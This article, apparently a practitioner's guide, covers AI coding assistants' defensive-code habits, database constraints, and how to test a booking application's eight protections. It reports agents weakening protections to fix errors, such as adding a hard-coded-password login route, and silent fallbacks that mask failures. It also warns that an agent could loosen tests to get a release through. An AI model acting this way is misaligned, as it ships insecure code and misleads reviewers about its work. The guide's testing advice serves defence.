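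Those paths also take time to review. In *Early error handling gives away an agent built the feature in the wrong order*, a developer who reports reviewing thousands of agents' changes explains that a reviewer must work out which handlers guard against something real. In a large change, that work can distract from the feature. The developer recommends building one small working slice at a time and leaving most error handling until real errors appear. That is reasonable for error handling, but database constraints should not wait, because bad rows accumulate in the meantime.

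### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older coding model, recommends a prompt for coding agents that forbids "broad catches or silent defaults" and "success-shaped fallbacks". The second phrase fits the "Booked" message well. The prompt also forbids returning early on invalid input without a log entry or notification. The guide had the same wording in March 2026.

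Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction against over-engineering. Under this instruction, Claude should trust internal code and the framework's guarantees, leave out validation for impossible scenarios, and "only validate at system boundaries", such as user input and external APIs.

Anthropic seems to have added the instruction to its guide between October 2025 and late January 2026. The October version doesn't contain it, and a prompt library had a copy, *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, by late January. The instruction was still in the guide in early December 2026, as a remedy for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The guide recommends testing such model-specific techniques before applying them to other models.

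The rule also appeared in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. Anthropic did not publish that prompt, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), but users could see parts of it while the program ran. Two outside accounts, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* and a blog post by Jamie (May 2026), quote the rule.

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published on 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It explained that fixed rules had prevented serious mistakes by older models but were wrong for some requests, and that newer models could use their judgement.

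In the announcement's example, Anthropic replaced an instruction for Claude to write no code comments by default with one to write code that "reads like the surrounding code". The validation rule is still in the public guide, but Anthropic did not say whether it is still in Claude Code's prompt.

### What the instructions can and cannot show

These instructions suggest that the habit is real, since a company has little reason to forbid something its models never do, but they don't show how common it is. Anthropic's description of over-engineering in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentions extra files, abstractions and flexibility, but not extra validation. The July cut doesn't show that newer models have lost the habit either, because a silent fallback could pass the evaluations if they graded code mainly by running tests. *The Coming Loop*, an essay from June 2026, reports little improvement and says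 that agents left to work alone were producing worse code than in the previous autumn.

Anthropic's rule could also suppress a necessary check, because the rule depends on the model's prediction of what can't happen. A model that reads one function at a time may treat two simultaneous requests for a member's fifth booking as impossible. A model might also leave `CHECK (ends_at > starts_at)` out of the schema because `BookingRequest` already rejects such bookings and the database seems internal. But if the browser queries Supabase directly, the database is the boundary where user input enters. How often this happens is unknown.

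OpenAI's wording carries less of this risk because it mostly concerns what happens after a check fails. The club's rules file could combine the two approaches and state the exceptions:

```text
# Errors

- Catch an error only if the code can recover from it or tell the
  member what to do. Let all other errors reach FastAPI.
- Never invent a value to replace one that is missing or that the
  program failed to load.
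- In a handler, trust fields that a Pydantic model has checked.
- Keep schema constraints and ownership checks even if other code
  makes the same check.
```

For a single feature, Zac recommends listing the failures to handle, such as a network timeout or malformed JSON, instead of asking for "appropriate error handling". A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a second pass in which the model replaces any placeholder value with a descriptive error. They found that models often break such instructions on the first attempt but can recognise and fix the violations afterwards.

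### Too many checks and too few in one program

The commits that Liu and colleagues studied also contained thousands of possible security flaws, many involving unchecked input. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot put a user-supplied table name straight into an SQL query. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) used commits, ChatGPT conversations and 20 interviews to classify problems that developers had attributed to AI. The list includes over-engineered solutions, but also 44 instances of unhandled edge cases and 13 of inadequate error handling or defensive checks. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined the files that control how software is built and found that agents' changes introduced 63 cases of missing error handling.

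These are collections of many projects, so they don't show how often both faults occur in the same program. But the combination is likely for two reasons.

One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The LessWrong post blames it because it discourages code that crashes or fails tests, and Karpathy also suspects it. Neither gives direct evidence, but this explanation would account for both the excess error handling and the missing ownership checks. Catching every error makes a crash less likely, and a test in which members cancel their own bookings passes with or without an ownership check.

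Assistants also respond to a visible error by adding a check where it appeared. *The Coming Loop* describes models as adding a local defence in response to every local failure. Tufano and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations. In one, a user reported that a value called `items` was "not iterable", and ChatGPT added a test that it existed and was a list. That may have been the right repair, or it may have hidden a fault in the code that should have supplied the list. A missing ownership check produces no error message, so this process never adds the check.

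A cancellation endpoint could easily have both faults:

```python
@app.delete("/bookings/{booking_id}")
def cancel_booking(booking_id: int, member=Depends(current_member)):
    if booking_id is None or not isinstance(booking_id, int):
        raise HTTPException(422, "Invalid booking number")
    try:
        delete_booking(booking_id)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not cancel booking %s", booking_id)
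    return {"status": "Cancelled"}
```

The `if` test is useless because FastAPI has already converted the booking number to an integer or rejected the request. The `try` block hides any database error. Nothing compares the booking's owner with `member.id`, so without row-level security, member 12 can cancel member 5's booking. With the `cancel_own` policy, the database deletes nothing, but member 12 still sees "Cancelled". Zac warns that this kind of handling makes a system look more robust than it is. A reviewer could easily approve this function because it looks careful.

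## Checking that the protections are present and work

A tester can expose the missing ownership check in `cancel_booking` in about a minute by logging in as member 12, cancelling member 5's booking, and checking whether the row is still in the table. The tests for the other seven protections are nearly as simple. These tests need a separate copy of the application with its own PostgreSQL database, because testing a missing protection can damage the data.

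### An acceptance procedure

Start by listing the rules that the database actually holds. PostgreSQL records them in its catalogue, a set of system tables and views:

```sql
-- constraints
SELECT conrelid::regclass, conname, convalidated, pg_get_constraintdef(oid)
FROM pg_constraint WHERE connamespace = 'public'::regnamespace;

-- columns that accept missing values
SELECT table_name, column_name FROM information_schema.columns
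WHERE table_schema = 'public' AND is_nullable = 'YES';

-- indexes, triggers and access policies
SELECT indexdef FROM pg_indexes WHERE schemaname = 'public';
SELECT tgrelid::regclass, tgname, tgenabled
FROM pg_trigger WHERE NOT tgisinternal;
SELECT tablename, policyname, roles, cmd, qual, with_check FROM pg_policies;

-- is row-level security on, and who owns the table?
SELECT relrowsecurity, pg_get_userbyid(relowner)
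FROM pg_class WHERE oid = 'bookings'::regclass;
```

Every column in the club's schema is required, so the query for columns that accept missing values should return no rows. The email rule appears among the indexes, not the constraints. A `D` beside a trigger means it is disabled. `club_api` should not own `bookings`, or the access policies will have no effect.

The database catalogue shows that a rule exists, but not that it is correct. Lovable's security scan in 2025 had roughly the same limit, so a policy that gave everyone access could pass it.

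The next check is to send the API malformed requests, with missing fields, wrong types, negative numbers, unknown fields and very long text. Each should get a status in the 400s and a message that identifies the problem. A 500 is a failure even if no data reached the table.

Schemathesis, a free tool, can generate such requests from an API's OpenAPI description, which FastAPI produces automatically. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, the Turku thesis, ran it against 75 generated backends, and 70 of the 161 findings were 500 errors. In one payment service, an amount of `9e999` passed the type check and then overflowed in the database. The club's corrected handler has a similar fault. A note containing the null character (`\u0000`) passes `BookingRequest`, but PostgreSQL can't store that character as text, so the member sees a 500 error.

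The next test is to bypass the API and write bad rows with SQL. It should use the account that owns the tables, because the access policies could otherwise reject a row before the constraint does.

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO bookings (member_id, room_id, room_capacity,
                      starts_at, ends_at, attendees, layout)
VALUES (5, 3, 20, now() + interval '1 day',
        now() + interval '1 day', 6, 'tables');
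ROLLBACK;
```

A test of `ends_after_start` should try to insert a booking that starts and ends at the same time, such as 14:00 to 14:00. The `no_overlap` constraint builds a time range from the two values, and here the range is empty and overlaps nothing, so only `ends_after_start` stops the booking. A booking from 15:00 to 14:00 would be a weaker test, because PostgreSQL can't build a range that runs backwards and would reject the row even without `ends_after_start`. Since a different rule can cause the rejection, a test should also check which rule rejected the row.

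A tester can check access rules by acting as the wrong user, for example by logging in as member 12 and trying to cancel member 5's booking. The tester then needs to look in the table, because the faulty endpoint answers "Cancelled" whether or not it cancels the booking. A second test repeats the request without logging in. If administrators can close accounts, a third test sends the request from a session that began before the account was closed. *Inside the benchmark* (Chaddha and Cao) describes an AI-built insurance application in which closed accounts kept working because the code checked that a session existed but not that its user was still active.

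An administrator should be able to cancel the same booking. The `cancel_own` policy would fail this test because it makes no exception for administrators, so the club needs another policy for them.

The final test makes conflicting bookings at the same time, using two database sessions. Member 12 starts with four upcoming bookings. Session A begins a transaction and inserts a booking of room 1 without committing it. Session B then inserts a booking of room 2 for the same member. B's insert should hang until A commits and then fail with the trigger's message. If it succeeds immediately, simultaneous bookings can exceed the limit. This test is more reliable than sending many requests and hoping that two overlap. The same method works for duplicate emails and overlapping bookings.

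Manual testing for the Turku thesis found two race conditions of this kind. A payment service written by GPT-5.2 charged the same order more than once when requests arrived at the same time, and a service written by Gemini 2.5 Pro stored duplicate events.

### Tests for the eight protections

In the table, room 3 holds 20 people, member 5 has booked it from 14:00 to 15:00 as booking 17, and `ana@example.com` belongs to an existing member. Several rows include a request that should succeed, because an API that rejected every request would pass all the other tests.

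| Protection | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Required fields and types | Omit `ends_at`; send `"six"` as `attendees`; insert a row with no end time | 422 for both requests, and the database refuses the row |
| 2. End after start | Book from 16:00 to 16:00 through the API, then with SQL | 422, then an error from `ends_after_start` |
| 3. Unique member email | Sign up as `Ana@example.com`; change another member's address to it; try two sign-ups with a new address at once | 409 for the first two, and one new member from the last |
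| 4. The room exists | Book room 99; delete room 3 | 422, and the deletion fails |
| 5. No overlapping bookings | Book room 3 from 14:30 to 15:30; book it from 15:00 to 16:00; insert two overlapping bookings at once | 409; success; exactly one new row |
| 6. Members cancel only their own bookings | Cancel booking 17 as member 12, without logging in, and as member 5 | The first two fail and leave the row in place, and the last succeeds |
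| 7. Attendees within capacity | Book room 3 for 21 people, then for 20; lower its capacity to 10 | 422; success; the database refuses the change |
| 8. At most five upcoming bookings | Request a sixth; cancel one and try again; with four, insert two at once | 409; success; exactly one new row |

The tests should calculate dates from the current time. The limit applies only to upcoming bookings, so a test with a hard-coded date of 12 December would start failing on the 13th, even though the trigger still worked.

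### Repeating the tests after each change

Deng and colleagues read the code and commit history behind each of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their study to find out how it arose. In 110 cases (9.3%), the agent had applied a protection in one place but not in others. In one application, the agent added an API key check to a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers open. Another 100 cases (8.4%) arose when the agent fixed an error by weakening a protection. For example, after a login error from Supabase, an agent added a second login route with a hard-coded password.

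Another 50 were tasks that the agent had postponed and nobody finished. One live application had a comment to add password verification later, and meanwhile it logged in anyone who entered a registered email address.

These causes are the researchers' interpretations, but they are a good reason to run the whole table after every change, even those that seem unrelated to bookings.

### Which checks can block a release

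Almost all of this can run automatically. A continuous integration service, which runs commands on every proposed change, can build an empty database from the project's schema files, start the API, run the tests and block the release if any fail. The database needs to be PostgreSQL, because SQLite, which some projects use for faster tests, has no exclusion constraints or row-level security.

The service can also compare the output of the catalogue queries with a saved copy. This catches a dropped constraint even if nobody wrote a test for it. The same queries should run on the live database after each release, because its schema may no longer match the files.

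Warnings from static analysers are less suitable for blocking releases. In the Turku thesis, 26% to 48% of warnings were false alarms, depending on which model wrote the code. Developers who have to clear all of them will probably start ignoring them. Blocking releases on a few specific rules, such as a ban on passwords in the code, is more practical.

A person still has to decide whether the rules are right. A person should also approve any change to the tests or the saved catalogue output, because an agent told to get a release through could loosen a test to do so.

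### Tests written by the same assistant

An assistant that left out the ownership check when it wrote the cancellation endpoint will probably not test for it either. For example, none of Kimi-K3's 33 checks of its own configuration importer used a malicious file. If the assistant bases a test on what the existing code does, the test can even make a fault permanent by requiring the faulty behavior.

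It is safer to write the tests from the list of protections, preferably before the code exists and in a new session or with another model. The developer should also see each test fail once. If the overlap test still passes after the developer drops `no_overlap` from a scratch copy of the database, it isn't testing that constraint.

### The arithmetic of consistency

Suppose that an assistant includes each of the eight protections 90% of the time. If the eight are independent, the chance of getting all of them is:

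0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

More than half of the applications would therefore lack at least one of the eight protections. For 95% of applications to have all eight, each protection would have to be present about 99.4% of the time.

The protections are probably not independent, because an assistant that writes a careful schema is likely to include several of them, and one that writes bare tables will miss several. The share of applications with all eight is therefore probably somewhat above the 43% that independence would give. It would be 90% if the omissions always fell in the same applications, and 20% (1 − 8 × 0.1) if no application had more than one omission.

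The assumption of equal rates is less realistic. An assistant will almost never include the limit of five unless asked, so the chance of getting all eight protections is close to zero, however reliably it includes the other seven.

A few good results don't establish that an assistant is reliable. Suppose a developer has it build the application 20 times and finds the ownership check every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.139, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be nearly 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, here 15%. Deng and colleagues used this rule when two outside researchers audited 20 of their applications and found nothing that the main audit had missed. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

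That calculation applies to the assistant, and only for the same model and request. Repeated runs can produce similar results. In the tennis-court study, totals under the same conditions differed by at most two failures. But runs can also differ in important ways. In the Turku thesis, GPT-5.2 received each prompt five times, and for one task at least two of the five backends let anyone register as an administrator.

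A developer with one finished application can usually find out whether the database rejects a bad row by trying to insert it once, so they don't need to know the assistant's failure rate.

### What each way of finding faults misses

The acceptance tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of. To look for others, a developer can use static analysis, automated attacks on the running application, or review by a model or a person. Chaddha and Cao tried four tools on three applications (for banking, healthcare and insurance) that they had built with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

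| Tool | Method | Real faults found, of 74 | Critical or high, of 21 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Static analysis | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Invicti | Automated attacks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Code | A model reads the code | 41 | 13 | 24 |
| Neo | A model reads the code and attacks the application | 66 | 21 | 5 |

ProjectDiscovery owns Neo and published the comparison, and its own staff decided which findings were valid. The total of 74 also leaves out any faults that all the tools missed. The ranking of products is therefore weak evidence, but the examples are useful. In the banking application, somebody could dispute a $10 payment and receive a refund of $999,999.99, because the application didn't compare the refund with the payment. A static analyser has no rule for that, or for a club's limit of five bookings.

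**Static analysis** does better on standard weaknesses, though not reliably. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people check 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness, and found that 39% were vulnerable. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep detected 54%, and 52% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the true 61%, only because its missed faults and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

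The choice of checking method can change a study's conclusion. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three open models. Tools that check for errors while a program runs flagged 9.3% of the models' programs and 2.6% of the human ones. But the static analyser clang-tidy flagged the human code more often, at 59.2% compared with 28–34% for the models' code.

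**Automated attacks** on a running application produce firmer evidence, but only for the parts they can reach. The scanner in the Turku thesis never got past the login of the backends with user roles, because only an administrator could create accounts and no administrator existed. A scanner also has no information about what the application should forbid, so if member 12 cancels member 5's booking, it records an ordinary successful request.

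**Review by a second model** can take the code's purpose into account. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* tested how well five models judged whether 42 Java functions followed OWASP's input validation practices. GPT-4.1, now an old model, did best, with an average F1 of 0.93 when the prompt included related weaknesses and examples of bad code. Models had trouble telling whether a failed check stopped the function and whether a numeric range was right. GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 0.89 with the basic prompt to 0.75 when the prompt also included the code of functions called by the one under review, apparently because the extra code was a distraction.

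A model that only reads code also raises false alarms. In the banking application, Claude warned that users could make themselves administrators, because an endpoint copied every field of a request into the user's record. But a Pydantic model in another file allowed only five harmless fields. Sending one request with the role set to "admin" would have shown that the warning was wrong. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) also reports that models' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context.

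Deng and colleagues found that about 44% of the distinct faults their AI auditors reported were not confirmed. The auditors reported 2,125 candidates. An agent then traced each one through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287, and human reviewers accepted 1,186 of those. The same process found 95.7% of the known faults in Juice Shop, an application built to be vulnerable. For the club, a model from a different company is probably the better reviewer, since different models tend to succeed on different tasks, and it should have to demonstrate each fault on a test copy.

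**Human review** found the faults that the scanners in the Turku thesis had missed, including race conditions and those that let users make themselves administrators. It confirmed flaws in 22 of the 30 backends examined, although those 30 were chosen as the best and worst by earlier scores, not at random. Review takes time and expertise, and the club's developer may have little of either, which is another reason to begin with the table of tests.

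### Repairs that remove only the bad pattern

Developers often paste flagged code back into an assistant and ask for a fix. Rashidi tested this with 21 short programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Java, each containing one well-known vulnerability. Seven open-weight models produced 131 repairs. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the insecure pattern and added the expected defence.

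The models succeeded 77% of the time. In 16% of all repairs, they removed the insecure pattern without adding the defence. For example, a model could delete the call to a weak hash function and leave the application storing passwords as plain text. A scanner that searches for the weak function would report the code as clean.

| Vulnerability | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| SQL built from user input, four programs | 27 of 28 |
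| Fetching any address a user supplies | 4 of 5 |
| File path that leads outside its folder, Python | 2 of 7 |
| Redirecting users to any address | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi concludes that models do well when a fix means substituting a standard library function and badly when it means adding a check. The results fit this only loosely. Most repairs to code that fetches addresses succeeded, although they required a new check, while repairs to two of the three programs with weak password hashes succeeded only 43% and 57% of the time. The samples are small, and because repairs were scored by matching text patterns, a correct but unusual defence could be counted as missing.

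After a repair, the developer should repeat the attack that exposed the fault, then make an ordinary request to check that the feature still works. For example, an assistant might stop member 12 from cancelling member 5's booking by removing the cancellation endpoint, which would also prevent member 5 from cancelling it.

### Do developers overestimate their code?

An early experiment suggested that assistants make people overconfident. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used Codex, a now very old OpenAI model.

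Other early studies disagreed about the code itself. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write code for a shopping list in C, and the students with Codex produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure code on a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one.

Two experiments from 2026 found no clear harm from AI assistance. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a web application in Flask. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Among the 138 working solutions, security scores averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

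The results for individual weaknesses are more relevant to the club:

| Fault | Without AI | With Gemini (average of both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Inadequate input validation | 83% | 84% |

Gemini seems to have helped where a standard library provides the protection. It did not improve input validation, even though the instructions told everyone to pay attention to security. These were chat versions of Gemini, so a current coding agent might do better.

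*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) looked at confidence directly. Each of 44 professional developers worked on one Java task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. Copilot raised the share who got the harder task working from 45% to 91%. No solution, with or without Copilot, was fully secure by the researchers' strict criteria.

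Most participants nevertheless believed that their code was secure. Only eight recognised that their solution was insecure when working without Copilot, and only three when working with it. This difference is in the same direction as the result from Perry and colleagues but was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that developers overestimate the security of their code with or without an assistant.

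Only two participants deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot, although every participant knew that the researchers would assess it. One asked for a security review, received several sound recommendations, and finished the task without acting on them.
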